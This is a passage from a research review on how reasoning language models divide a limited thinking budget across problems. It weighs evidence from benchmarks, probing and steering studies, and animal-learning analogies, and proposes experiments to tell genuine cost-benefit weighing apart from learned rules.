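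If all questions carry the same points and the model can't tell which need the least thinking, question 1 is as good a starting place as any. The mistake is to stay on a question after it has turned out to need a lot of thinking. To estimate how much this hurts scores, the researchers also had each model solve every question separately with an equal share of the budget. With 5 questions, the models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when they divided the budget themselves. With 20, all seven did worse than with equal shares, by an average of 5.0 percentage points. Some of that loss may come from having 19 other questions in the prompt.

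The falling correlation with difficulty is hard to interpret. Fan and colleagues see it as a sign that models react to difficulty while working on a question instead of planning for it. But a model that allocated scarce tokens well would also skip the hardest questions, which would lower the correlation.

### How closely effort should follow points

The correlations between effort and points are weaker evidence that models ignore stakes than they seem, because even an ideal allocator would not produce a correlation of 1. In the four-question exam, the best plan gives nothing to the question with the most points and the most tokens to the question with the fewest, so its rank correlation between tokens and points is −0.8. When question 1 is worth 18 points, the best plan's correlation is +0.63.

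Over many questions, the correlation between points and tokens spent for an ideal allocator depends on how much the questions vary in the tokens they need. Suppose that points and tokens needed are unrelated, that each is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and that the budget covers a third of the tokens needed to solve everything. The correlation is then 0.64. If instead half the questions need ten times as many tokens as the other half, and the budget covers only a twelfth of the total needed, an ideal allocator solves nearly all the questions in the half that needs fewer tokens and none in the other half. The correlation falls to 0.16. Questions that the model can't solve lower it further, because an ideal allocator spends no tokens on them, however many points they carry.

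The average correlation of 0.11 in the longest exams could therefore be far from ideal or quite close to it. Correlations in those exams also differed between models, at 0.17 to 0.23 for the three Qwen3 models and about zero for both DeepSeek-V4 models.

Another of the researchers' tests accounts for how many tokens each question takes. They gave each model every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, and scored each question by dividing its points by the tokens used. Questions the model got wrong scored zero. They then compared the questions the model had worked on in the exam with an equal number of the highest-scoring questions. An ideal allocator would have an overlap close to 1. In ten-question exams with random points and the easiest questions first, the average overlap was 0.59, the same as random choice would give. The questions the models worked on had an overlap of 0.76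 with the earliest questions.

This is better evidence of poor allocation than the correlations are, but the measure is rough because it estimates how much thinking each question needs from a single run. The easiest questions came first in these exams, so even a model that worked in order should have beaten chance if easier questions reliably needed less thinking. It did not, which suggests that either the difficulty labels or the estimates of thinking needed were inaccurate.

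When asked to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not choose better questions. The researchers added two sentences saying that questions differ in difficulty and cost, and that the model should plan how to use its budget wisely. In 20-question exams, the five smaller models then worked on 54% of the questions, up from 40%, but still followed the printed order about as closely as before. Their effort also became less correlated with the points each question was worth. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.03.

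### When the first questions are worth the least

The exams with the hardest questions first are a more demanding test. If the hard questions also carry the fewest points, a model should skip ahead to the easier ones. The two DeepSeek-V4 models mostly didn't, and they scored 16 and 19 percentage points lower than on the same exams with the easy questions first.

The other five models lost little or nothing, and they seem to have adjusted their order of work to the points. The table shows how closely each model followed the printed order when the hardest questions came first. Within a row, the questions and their printed order are the same, and only the points differ.

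| Model | Hard questions worth most | All worth the same | Hard questions worth least |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55 | 0.26 | −0.25 |

All five models followed the printed order least when the least valuable questions came first, and Qwen3-32B tended to work backwards. This suggests that models don't ignore points altogether. It doesn't show that they weigh points against the thinking each question takes, since simply starting with the questions worth most would have the same effect. The same models hardly reacted when points were assigned at random, perhaps because a steady rise in points down the page is easier to notice.

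Point values also help show whether a model weighs benefit against cost. A model that does so may still allocate tokens badly because it misjudges how many a question needs. But the prompt states the points, so that kind of misjudgment can't explain why a model ignores them.

### Tests on newer models

Fan and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *R^3-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It gave them contests of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with three easy, two medium and one hard. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the model used on such contests without a limit. In half of the tests, the model could use tools, and the budget limited its actions instead of its tokens.

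The researchers also ran every problem separately at several budget levels, five times at each, to measure the model's gain curves. They used these curves to calculate the best division of the budget. For the six leading models, this division scored higher than the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other.

Such a calculation uses recorded results, so it can favour a problem that the model solved by luck. No model could match it, so the gap overstates how badly the models chose. Prompt length explains little of the gap, at least in the two models tested for this. When a model saw all six problems but had to solve only one, its accuracy was on average 1.1 percentage points lower than when it saw that problem alone.

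When a model missed a problem that the best division would have included, under the tight budget it had most often used up its tokens or actions on other problems. Under the looser budget, it had more often made some progress on the problem and then stopped. A confidence threshold rule can explain why a model ran out of budget, but it can explain why a model stopped partway only if the model wrongly believed it had finished. Every problem was worth one point, so the experiment can't show whether a model would have kept working if a problem had been worth more.

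### Committing to a plan in advance

Some of these failures might come from losing track of the budget while working. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) separated planning from solving. It tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 30 configurations. Each model saw a set of about 30 problems from competition mathematics, science, programming or a mix of expert subjects. Before solving anything, it had to list the problems it would attempt, in order, and the number of tokens it would allocate to each.

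Nobody then carried out the plan. The researchers had already recorded whether each model solved each problem alone and how many tokens it used, and they scored the plan against those records. In the main test, the budget was half of what the model had used on the whole set. They scored each plan under two rules:

- When allocations are advisory, each problem uses the tokens it used in the record, and scoring stops when the next problem doesn't fit in the remaining budget.
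- When allocations bind, each problem uses exactly what the plan gave it, and earns its point only if that covers the recorded cost.

The efficiency score compares the plan with attempting the problems in random order and with the best possible selection:

efficiency = (plan's points − random order's points) ÷ (best selection's points − random order's points)

A score of 0 is no better than random order, and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.10 when allocations were advisory and −0.60 when they were binding. If random order would earn 8 points and the best selection 13, these averages correspond to 8.5 and 5 points.

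The advisory score shows that the models were only slightly better than chance at choosing and ordering problems. They had some idea of which problems needed less thinking. In a separate test using only problems the model had already solved, plans put the one of two problems that needed less thinking first 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The score is negative mainly because the models allocated too few tokens. Four-fifths of the problems in the plans got less than their recorded token use, typically about a quarter of it. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta checked this by keeping each plan's problems, order and total budget but changing the allocations. Giving each problem its recorded token use plus 20% recovered 89% of the gap between binding and advisory scores. Even an equal split recovered 57%, so the models would have scored better by dividing the tokens evenly than by using their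 own estimates.

The binding score is harsher than it looks, for two reasons. The random order used for comparison needs no estimates, because its problems always use their recorded tokens. The model was also asked to estimate the tokens each problem would need, but was not warned that a low estimate would lose the point. With that warning, it might have added a margin, though a normal margin would not make up for estimates that were four times too low.

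The number of tokens recorded for a problem isn't necessarily the fewest it needs, either. When the researchers told three models to solve problems within the tokens they had allocated, the models seldom kept to the limit, but all three solved more than before, with GLM 5.1 going from 8.8% to 17.1%. These were new attempts with a new prompt, so chance may account for some of the change.

*TRIAGE* gives every problem one point. If harder problems carried more points, a model could read their difficulty from the prompt instead of judging it. Equal points prevent this, but they also mean *TRIAGE* doesn't test stakes. Assigning points at random, as Fan and colleagues did, would have allowed it to test stakes as well as cost and feasibility, without revealing difficulty.

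### Tokens for questions a model cannot solve

A model should spend no tokens on a question it can't solve, however many points it is worth. In the ten-question exams with random points, 24% of the questions that models worked on were ones they had failed even when they could use 40,960 tokens on that question alone. These questions took 32% of the reasoning tokens, about one and a half times as many per question as the others. This waste differs from reasoning past a correct answer because the model never reaches a correct answer.

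Some of this waste is not a mistake, since a model may have to start on a question to find out how hard it is, and one failed attempt doesn't prove that the model can't answer the question. A confidence threshold rule would produce the same waste.

Some questions can't be answered because they leave out necessary information. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta mixed these into sets of science questions until they made up 25%, 50%, 75% or all of a set. On average, the models' plans gave the unanswerable questions 51% of the tokens, only a little better than the 62.5% they would have received if tokens were spread evenly over every question. Across the ten models tested with and without extended reasoning, plans left out more of the unanswerable questions with it (47%) than without it (26%).

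Overconfidence may be part of the reason. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model received nine offers of programming work, one after another. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It earned $1 if it accepted a task and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could do half of them, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average.

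Every model overestimated its chances and kept doing so after repeated failures. Some still learned to be more selective about which offers they accepted. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as often as before and made almost no profit.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates. If so, a model could weigh costs and benefits correctly and still waste tokens on a hopeless question because it overestimates its chance of success. But the evidence for rational decisions is weaker than it sounds. The models consistently accepted when their stated chance of success was above some cut-off and declined when it was below. The researchers used these cut-offs to estimate how much each model valued money, then checked that it always preferred more. That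 check can't fail, because their formula makes the value of each extra dollar a positive multiple of the value of the one before.

The payoffs never changed, so the consistent cut-off could also come from a fixed confidence threshold. If success had earned $3 and failure had still cost $1, the break-even chance would have been 25% instead of 50%, and a model that weighs payoffs should have accepted many more offers. The researchers also switched off hidden reasoning so that models couldn't solve a task before estimating their chances. The results therefore concern whether models attempt a task, not how long they think about it.

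### Training a model to skip

Developers can also train a model to decline problems. Zhao, Tian and colleagues did this in *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small non-reasoning model. Each exam had one grade-school problem, one harder mathematics problem and one from the AIME competition. The model saw all three at once but had to answer them in order, and during training it had 1,024 tokens for the whole exam. Before each problem, it either predicted whether its solution would take under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more, or chose to skip the problem.

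The researchers first fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, labelled with their actual lengths, and on problems it had repeatedly failed, labelled as ones to skip. They then used reinforcement learning, giving the model one point for each problem where both its answer and its predicted length were right.

The gains were largest in exams that put the competition problem first and allowed only 512 tokens. The original model averaged 0.15 correct answers out of three, and the trained model averaged 0.93. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters, averaged 0.49 without this training. The original model usually ran out of tokens before the last problem and solved it only 2% of the time, compared with 43% for the trained model.

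Better use of a scarce budget explains only some of this improvement. With 4,096 tokens, the trained model averaged 1.13 and the original 0.64. Neither did noticeably worse with 2,048 tokens, so the budget was no longer limiting their scores. The trained model still led by about 0.5, compared with about 0.8 when tokens were scarcest. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from solving problems better, and about 0.3 from dividing tokens better.

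Predicting lengths made the model more robust to a change in budget. The researchers trained another version only for correct answers, without length labels. On exams with the competition problem first, this version did slightly better than the one that predicted lengths at the training budget of 1,024 tokens, with 1.19 correct answers against 1.12. When the budget was halved, it fell to 0.68, while the version that predicted lengths fell only to 0.93.

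That doesn't show that the model weighs each problem against the budget. Zhao and colleagues labelled a problem as one to skip if the model kept failing it, regardless of how many tokens remained or what the problem was worth. Competition problems also look different from grade-school ones, so a cue-based rule of skipping anything that resembles one would work at either budget. The researchers rescored the exams with three points for competition problems, two for the middle level and one for grade-school problems, and the trained model kept its lead over the original. But it had written those answers without seeing any point values, so the rescoring doesn't test whether it would skip less when a hard problem is worth more.

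## Finding and changing the internal signals that set thinking length

A model that skips a competition problem may have compared how much thinking it would take with how many points it was worth, or may just have recognised the kind of problem. Looking inside the network could help show which it did, because the two processes require different information.

A network that weighs costs and benefits has to carry signals for how much further thinking would improve the answer, what a correct answer is worth, and what thinking costs. Its stopping rule compares these signals, so they must combine into one quantity that controls when the network writes the closing marker. Strengthening the stakes signal or weakening the cost signal should then lengthen the trace, except where further thinking wouldn't improve the answer. A network that only writes more about harder problems needs just a difficulty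 signal. A network whose trade-off was fixed during training doesn't need signals for stakes or cost either.

### Probes and steering

For each token a language model processes, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. A probe is a small statistical model that predicts some quantity from these numbers. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. Researchers fit the weights on some problems and test them on others. If a probe predicts trace length on new problems, the activations contain information about length.

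The network may not use that information, so researchers test whether a signal has any effect by changing it. In a method called steering, they choose a direction (a list of numbers, one for each activation), add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes, and measure whether the trace gets longer or shorter.

### Length before the first token

In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied both tools to reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Their probe read the activations at the marker that opens the trace, before the model had written anything. Its predictions correlated with the actual number of reasoning tokens at more than 0.8.

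They then subtracted the average activations for the easiest level from those for each of the four harder levels. The four differences pointed in almost exactly the same direction and grew with difficulty. Adding this direction lengthened the traces, and subtracting it shortened them without changing the length of the final answer. Subtracting it also raised the score of the closing marker, which made the model more likely to stop.

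Sheng and colleagues conclude that models plan the length of their reasoning in advance. The probe alone doesn't show this, because length can be predictable without being planned. A problem that needs many steps will usually get a long trace even if the model decides when to stop one token at a time. The steering result is stronger evidence. The researchers built the steering direction from difficulty, not length, so its effect suggests that an internal signal for difficulty influences how long the model thinks. This would happen if the model weighed difficulty against stakes and cost, but also if it simply thought longer about harder problems. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it varied neither the stakes nor the price of tokens.

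The question's wording contains some of the information that such probes pick up. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) predicted the length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to GSM8K questions. Always guessing the median length gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A probe at the end of the prompt reduced the error to 42.3. A model that used only the prompt's words and length reduced it to 50.5, about half the probe's improvement. The study mainly used ordinary instruction-following models and responses of at most 1,024 tokens, so the proportion could differ for long reasoning traces.

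### Progress through a trace

Merzouk and colleagues also estimated the remaining length at every token. In 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, these estimates were more accurate than counting down from the estimate made at the end of the prompt, so the activations gain information about length as the model writes. In Qwen3-4B's answers, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", compared with an average fall of 0.7 tokens at similar positions elsewhere.

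The probe's length estimate may rise after "Wait" simply because that word tends to appear in long answers, and not because the model has detected that more work remains. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the probe's direction changed its average answer length from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283. The researchers did not compare this with steering along random directions, and they say it remains open whether the model normally uses the estimate.

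Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, found that a linear probe could read relative progress through a reasoning trace, such as being 60% of the way through, in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Shifting the activations towards greater progress made the reasoning shorter. On a question about seating eight people round a table, the unchanged model had not finished after 2,048 tokens, while the steered model reached the right answer in 806.

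This intervention is weak evidence that the model tracks its own progress. Eisenstadt and colleagues changed only the last layer, whose activations the network converts directly into a score for each possible next token. Adding a fixed direction there is nearly the same as adding a fixed bonus or penalty to each token's score. That could shorten a trace by favouring words that conclude an argument, even if the model doesn't track its progress. The probe's success is also ambiguous. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that the signal weakens on longer traces and cautions that it may partly reflect the number of tokens so far and the usual length of traces.

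Even a perfect progress signal wouldn't be enough for weighing whether to keep thinking, because it could show that a trace is 90% complete but not whether the last 10% is worth writing.

### Difficulty, confidence and expected gain

A model that weighs difficulty when deciding how long to think has to estimate how hard a question is for itself, not for people. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of difficulty on questions from a school mathematics competition, using probes on activations from before the model began to answer. The probes' predictions of how hard students had found a question had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the actual difficulty, but their predictions of the model's own success rate reached only 0.40 to 0.64. For gpt-oss-20b, the correlation with its own success rate fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort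 to 0.40 at high. These correlations may be low partly because gpt-oss-20b's success rate was estimated from only five attempts per question.

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the length of gpt-oss-20b's traces follows how hard humans find a problem rather than how likely the model is to fail. If so, the model would be using extra tokens on problems it can already solve, which would be a poor use of effort. But its traces were also longer on questions where it succeeded less often, and plotting length against each kind of difficulty separately can't show which one it follows.

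Models' internal difficulty signals don't seem to come from wording alone or from training in reasoning. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), a probe still tracked difficulty after the researchers controlled for prompt length and topic. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found that, before a model generated its first token, difficulty was no easier to read in reasoning models than in comparable ordinary models. Training in reasoning may therefore change how a model uses the signal more than it changes the signal itself.

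Once a trace has begun, probes can also predict how likely it is to succeed. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a probe applied after only four reasoning tokens ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 84% of the time. At that point, the probe is probably detecting mostly how easy the question is. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that later, once the model has produced an intermediate answer, its activations contain a well-calibrated signal of whether that answer is correct.

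Models often keep reasoning even when this signal is strong. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) ended traces as soon as a probe was 95% confident of the answer, which cut token use by 68% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while keeping 97% of the original performance.

The tokens saved by stopping early are weaker evidence against the idea that the model weighs the benefit of thinking against its cost. Suppose a correct answer is worth a dollar and the model normally gets 90% right. If stopping early keeps 97% of that performance, accuracy falls by 2.7 percentage points, which loses 2.7 cents per question on average. At $10 per million tokens, that money buys 2,700 tokens, so it would be better to continue if stopping early saves fewer than that.

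The expected gain from more thinking is distinct from both difficulty and confidence. The closest method to a probe for this gain is *Re-FORC*, which trains a small add-on to forecast a reasoning model's reward for different amounts of further thinking. Using the forecasts to end unpromising reasoning traces cut computation by 26% without reducing accuracy. The add-on may work out the forecast itself, so its success doesn't show that the original model already had one.

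Lugoloobi and colleagues used a probe on models' internal signals to predict each model's chance of answering a question correctly. Their system subtracts a penalty for each model's cost from that chance and sends the question to the model with the highest result. On MATH, it matched the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b at high effort for about 70% less money. The researchers' formula, rather than the models themselves, weighs accuracy against cost.

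### What produces the closing marker

A correct answer often appears long before a trace ends. *DyCon* (2026) found that it first appears a median of 33% of the way through QwQ-32B's traces and 43% of the way through those of Qwen3-4B-Thinking. *SyncThink* (2026) looked at the later part of traces, where stopping would already have given good answers. The token that ends thinking typically ranked around 1,000th among the possible next tokens there, so the model was very unlikely to stop.

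An undated LessWrong post, *the termination circuit how reasoning models stop thinking*, offers an explanation based on Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning traces on GSM8K. It identifies the point in each trace after which the model's answer, if forced, stayed correct. The post puts this point about 30% of the way through the trace in one passage and about halfway in another. The score of the marker that ends thinking stayed low well past this point, then jumped when the model wrote a sentence stating its final answer. One component in layer 27 of 28 supplied about 40% of the score.

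To find out what triggered the jump, the author copied the model's own final-answer sentence into the middle of its reasoning:

| Inserted sentence | How often the closing marker became the most likely next token |
|---|---|
| The model's own correct answer, after the answer had settled | 94% |
| The same sentence with a different number | 8% |
| The model's own correct answer, before the answer had settled | 16% |
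| The answer to a different problem | 19% |
| A sentence that was not an answer | 0% |

The model still wrote coherently when its four most important late components were switched off, but it could not stop. The author infers that these components check whether the written answer matches one the network has already computed. The same mechanism appeared in Qwen3-8B and in Magistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model.

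Such a check would not obviously depend on stakes or cost, though either could still affect length by changing how soon the model states an answer. It also differs from a confidence threshold rule, because the network can have a settled answer for thousands of tokens and continue until it happens to write that answer down. The experiment doesn't explain how a trace ends when the model gives up, because the inserted sentences came from problems it had solved.

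The author found no single direction that could reliably make the model stop in the middle of a trace. This need not contradict Sheng and colleagues, who steered throughout a trace rather than trying to force a stop at one particular point. Steering throughout slightly changes the chance of stopping at thousands of points, and may also lead the model to state its answer sooner. A direction could therefore greatly change average length without being the mechanism that ends a trace.

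### A network that walks in circles

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) studied a much smaller network, with 1.29 million parameters, that seems to use extra moves as thinking time. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a maze, and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and lost 0.1 for every step, yet it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first few steps of a level.

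The network carries information from one step to the next, so a wasted move still gives it time to compute. A probe could be used to predict which way the network was going to push each box, and changing the signal the probe picked up often changed what the network did. The network's plans were worse than usual when it started moving in a circle, and they improved about 60% faster per step while it was circling than at other times.

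Taufeeque and colleagues then gave the network extra computation by showing it the same starting position six times before letting it move. About 75% of the early circles disappeared. When the researchers instead replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps without movement, the network followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. This is strong evidence that most of the circling serves to give the network more computation. These results would fit with weighing, since a better plan leaves less to gain from more thought, but they would fit just as well with a rule of waiting until the plan is good enough.

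The researchers also varied the penalty for thinking by training new versions of the network with penalties between 0.05 and 0.1 for standing still, while the penalty for a move stayed at 0.1. When the penalty for standing still was smaller, the network stood still more and circled less, but the total time it spent on the two stayed roughly the same. A weigher should generally think more when the penalty for thinking is halved. However, there may have been little left to gain, because the original network already solved 99.3% of levels like those it trained on. The researchers also trained a separate network for each penalty, as Hamrick and colleagues did in their spaceship experiments, so the result can't show whether one network would adjust to a new penalty.

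Taufeeque and colleagues found little sign that the network represents what it is doing. A probe for whether it was currently circling scored 31% on an accuracy measure where always answering "yes" scores 13%. The network predicts its total future score, including the penalty for each step, but the researchers found no separate values for competing plans. Training can apparently teach a network to take time to think without giving it a readable signal that it is doing so.

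### Signals for stakes and cost

No published study appears to have tested whether an internal signal for stakes or for the cost of thinking changes the length of a reasoning trace. The nearest work on stakes is *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, which steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using the difference between its average activations on 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes prompts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is not a reasoning model, and the experiment examined the content of its advice. Prompts about grave decisions also tend to differ from everyday ones in subject and tone, so the difference in activations may reflect those as well as stakes.

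*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) deals more directly with payoffs. It describes probes for the direction of each player's incentive in strategic games, but relates them to the model's choices and not to how long it thinks. For gpt-oss, the recordings were also made after the reasoning had ended, so they cannot show what set its length.

If a prompt offers $1,000 for a correct answer, the network has to process that figure, so a probe will probably be able to read it somewhere. Finding a readable stakes signal would therefore be only a small step. A more informative experiment would change the signal without changing the prompt, do the same with a signal for the price of tokens, and check whether the two have opposite effects on the closing marker. The result could still mislead if the stakes direction also carried a learned association between serious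 subjects and long answers. Finding the direction by comparing prompts that differ only in the amount at stake would reduce that risk.

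## Experiments that would separate weighing from learned rules

Published experiments on language models have varied the value of an answer or the amount of thinking available, but apparently none has varied both the value of an answer and a stated penalty per token. A researcher could do this with a few sentences in a prompt, software that deducts points for reasoning tokens, and enough runs to average out random variation. Five other designs would help interpret the result by changing what the payoff depends on, how hard a problem looks, what a currency is worth, how long the model may think, and which rule the model follows.

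### Changing stakes and price together

A researcher gives a model one problem under nine scoring rules, which combine three values for a correct answer with three prices per token. The prompt states both amounts, and the software deducts the charge from the score. On the simple gain curve used earlier (p₀ = 0.2, k = 0.001), the best trace lengths in tokens are:

| Value of a correct answer | 0.01 cents per token | 0.02 cents per token | 0.04 cents per token |
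|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2,079 | 1,386 | 693 |
| $2 | 2,773 | 2,079 | 1,386 |
| $4 | 3,466 | 2,773 | 2,079 |

If the model weighs benefit against cost, its traces should be equally long wherever the ratio of value to price is the same, as in the three cells with 2,079 tokens. If it follows a confidence threshold rule or a trade-off learned in training, its traces would be the same length in all nine cells.

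A cue-based rule is harder to exclude. It might add tokens when a prompt mentions a large prize and remove them when it mentions a high price, and the two effects could cancel out. Repeating the test on a harder problem, with k = 0.0005, would help because a model that weighs should then add 1,386 tokens for each doubling of the ratio, instead of 693. A rule that responds only to the amounts in the prompt would add the same number as before.

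Values learned in training could hide real weighing. Suppose training makes a correct answer worth $1 to the model, on top of the stated reward of $1. Doubling the stated reward and the token price then raises the total value of a correct answer only from $2 to $3, so the best trace length falls from 2,773 tokens to 2,485. Larger stated amounts reduce this problem, because an extra $1 hardly matters when a correct answer earns $100 and each token costs a cent.

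Experiments also need to control for the wording of the prompt. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how thinking changes the way models read words such as "some" and "or", matched its control sentences to the test sentence at 26 tokens and separately reported an earlier run with a 16-token control. In *Beyond the Opening* (2026), forcing the first word changed trace length, so a sentence about stakes might work only by changing the first word. Forcing the same first word in every condition would test this. If stakes still have an effect, the first word did not cause it, but if the effect disappears, the result is ambiguous, because a model that weighs costs might also begin differently when more is at stake.

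### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the logarithm of trace length has a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, so about two-thirds of traces are within a factor of 1.65 of the typical length. The number of runs needed in each condition is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference between the average logarithms in the two conditions. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 2,079 tokens against 2,773, δ is 0.288 and n is just over 47, so the researcher needs about 48 runs per condition.

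At $10 per million tokens, where doubling the stakes lengthens the best trace by only 16%, the same calculation gives 182 runs. Showing that length stays the same when stakes and price both double also takes more runs, because a small experiment will often miss a real difference. Ruling out a change more than half as large as the effect of doubling the stakes alone takes about 207 runs per condition. Nine conditions would use about 3.9 million tokens for one problem, which costs $39 at $10 per million.

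These figures apply to repeated runs on a single problem. A general conclusion requires testing many problems and comparing effort on the same problem at different stakes. Otherwise, differences in difficulty between problems would obscure the effect of stakes.

### Raising the payoff where thinking cannot help

A model might write more whenever a prompt mentions a large sum. To test for this, a researcher can compare a payoff that depends on the model's answer with one that doesn't. The researcher offers money for a correct answer in one prompt, and for a coin landing heads in another. Each prompt has a $1 and a $100 version, and tokens cost the same in all four.

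In the coin version, a correct answer is worth no more than a wrong one, so the stakes are zero whatever the prize. A model that weighs the stakes should therefore answer at once for either sum. When the money depends on being right, the larger sum should add about 4,600 tokens to its trace. Under a confidence threshold rule or a trained-in trade-off, the sum would not affect the trace length in either version. Under a cue-based rule triggered by large sums, the larger sum would lengthen the trace in both. Kool and colleagues applied the same logic to people by raising the rewards in two spaceship tasks, only one of which rewarded planning.

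Even a model that weighs costs and benefits might think for a while in the coin version, because training made correct answers valuable to it. The informative comparison is therefore between $1 and $100. A model could also misread the payoff rule. Researchers can check for this by asking it, in separate runs, whether the answer affects the payment.

A more specific cue-based rule might lengthen thinking only when a large sum depends on a correct answer. Researchers could test for this by offering $100 for a correct answer but telling the model that its answer has only a 1% chance of counting. A correct answer is then worth the same on average as in the $1 version, so a weigher that isn't especially averse to risk should think for about as long as in that version, whereas a model following the rule would think for much longer.

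### Problems that look harder or easier than they are

A researcher can collect problems that look harder or easier than they are, along with easy ones that look easy and hard ones that look hard. For example, the determinant of a six-by-six table of numbers looks laborious to calculate, but it is zero if two rows are identical. Counting the numbers below 10,000 whose digits add up to a prime takes a lot of work by hand, even though the problem can be stated in one plain sentence.

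Under a simple cue-based rule, trace length would depend on how hard the problem looks. Cost-benefit weighing, a confidence threshold and a trained-in trade-off can all respond to how the work is going, so under any of them length should depend more on how hard the problem actually is. The design can therefore provide evidence against a cue-based rule but can't distinguish among the other three.

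The researcher has to measure how difficult each problem is for the model being tested, not for people. Unusual notation can also add work, because the model has to decode it. Asking the model only to restate each problem would show how many tokens decoding takes.

Even a model that weighs stakes, difficulty and cost must first guess how hard a problem is from how it looks. If the problem looks hopeless and tokens are expensive, answering at once may be the best decision, even if a few hundred tokens would have revealed a shortcut. A low token price makes the test fairer because looking for a shortcut is then worthwhile.

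The results may also be mixed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in small grid worlds. When the agent needed a key to open a door, it always found the key and reached the goal. But keys also influenced its behaviour when they had no use, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in games. A model could likewise weigh costs and still respond to appearances, so researchers should compare the sizes of the two effects instead of looking for a model that shows only one.

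### A currency that loses its value

Psychologists who study animals have a standard way to distinguish a habit from an action that depends on its expected result. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had earned and the others an aversion to the second food. In a test where pressing produced nothing, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

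The control group matters because illness might make any rat press less. Both groups had learned to dislike a food, so the difference in pressing came from which food they disliked. Testing without food prevented the rats from learning during the test that pressing now produced something unpleasant. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

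A prompt could introduce a language model to two invented currencies, zorbs and tems, each worth one cent. Each correct answer earns 100 zorbs, and each token costs a hundredth of a real cent. The model also receives tems between problems, whatever it answers. After ten problems, the experimenter tells the model that one currency has lost half its value. Correct answers to the next problems still earn 100 zorbs, but the model gets no feedback on them.

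| Explanation | Tokens after zorbs lose half their value | Tokens after tems lose half their value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit weighing | 1,386 | 2,079 |
| Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 2,079 | 2,079 |
| Trained-in trade-off | 2,079 | 2,079 |
| Cue-based rule triggered by the number of zorbs | 2,079 | 2,079 |
| Cue-based rule triggered by talk of falling value | Shorter | Shorter |

Invented currencies are useful because a model is unlikely to have learned habits about them from its training text. Researchers can also copy the conversation just before the announcement, then continue one copy with the announcement and the other without it, which they can't do in experiments on rats.

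A model might not adjust at once even if it isn't following a habit. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, made sugar water unpleasant to thirsty rats that had learned to perform two actions in a row to get it. The next day, the rats performed the second action less, but reduced the first only if they had tasted the sugar water again. A model might similarly need to spend some zorbs at the new rate before its effort changes, so some trials should include a purchase after the announcement.

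The model could also be imitating people, since its training text contains many stories in which someone tries less hard after a reward loses value. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a check for experiments that claim to find human psychological processes in AI. Before the experiment, researchers ask models from other developers to predict its result from the same text. If they predict both the direction and the size of the effect, the experiment cannot distinguish a real process from a continuation of familiar text. When Schulz and Scheuber applied the check to a published study of "anxiety" in GPT-4, three such models predicted both correctly.

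Other models would probably predict that effort falls when zorbs lose value, so a drop alone would prove little. The exact size of the drop is more informative, because it depends on the tested model's own gain curve, which ordinary text does not describe.

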